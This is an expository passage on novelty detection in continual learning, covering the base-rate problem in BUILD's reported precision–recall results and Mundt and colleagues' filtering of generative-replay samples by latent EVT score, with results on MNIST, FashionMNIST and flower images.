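BUILD's results don't remove the base-rate problem. Gupta and colleagues report an area under the precision–recall curve of about 94% for BUILD on these ten tasks, but they treat *known* images as the positive class. A detector therefore scores well on this measure when most of the images it accepts are known. In the example with 10,000 images, 9,405 of the 9,410 accepted images are digits, a precision above 99.9%, but only 16% of the flags are right.

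### Rejecting the learner's own images

Generative replay allows a less demanding use of detection. The learner decodes a random code into an image, labels the image with its own classifier and trains on it along with the new task's data. A code from a gap between classes may produce an image between a 3 and an 8, which the classifier confidently labels "3". The next version of the model learns from this image and then generates its own training data, so errors can build up. If each round corrupted 5% of the labels that were still correct, only 81% would be correct after four rounds.

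Mundt and colleagues filter replay by discarding any code whose latent EVT score exceeds 0.01, and run the computationally intensive decoder only on the rest.

A false alarm does much less harm here than when a learner collects new data. If the filter rejects nine good codes out of ten, the learner can draw ten times as many. But if it always rejects codes for unusual handwriting, drawing more won't restore that handwriting, and later versions of the model may learn a narrower range of shapes for each digit. The filter also learns its boundaries partly from replayed images, which earlier filtering has already made less varied.

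In class-incremental tests with five pairs of classes, filtering raised final accuracy from 64.3% to 93.2% on MNIST and from 58.8% to 69.9% on FashionMNIST. The MNIST gain is large partly because unfiltered replay did badly with this model. Van de Ven and colleagues did nearly as well on the same digit pairs with generative replay in a different model, so good results on MNIST don't require rejecting samples.

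Mundt and colleagues also tried flower photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, adding one of five classes at a time. Filtering improved every type of generator they tested, but one that generates images pixel by pixel still deteriorated. With each new class, more of its images of earlier flowers turned into noise. The filter couldn't prevent this because it checks the code before decoding, and a typical code can still produce a bad image if the decoder has forgotten how to generate it.
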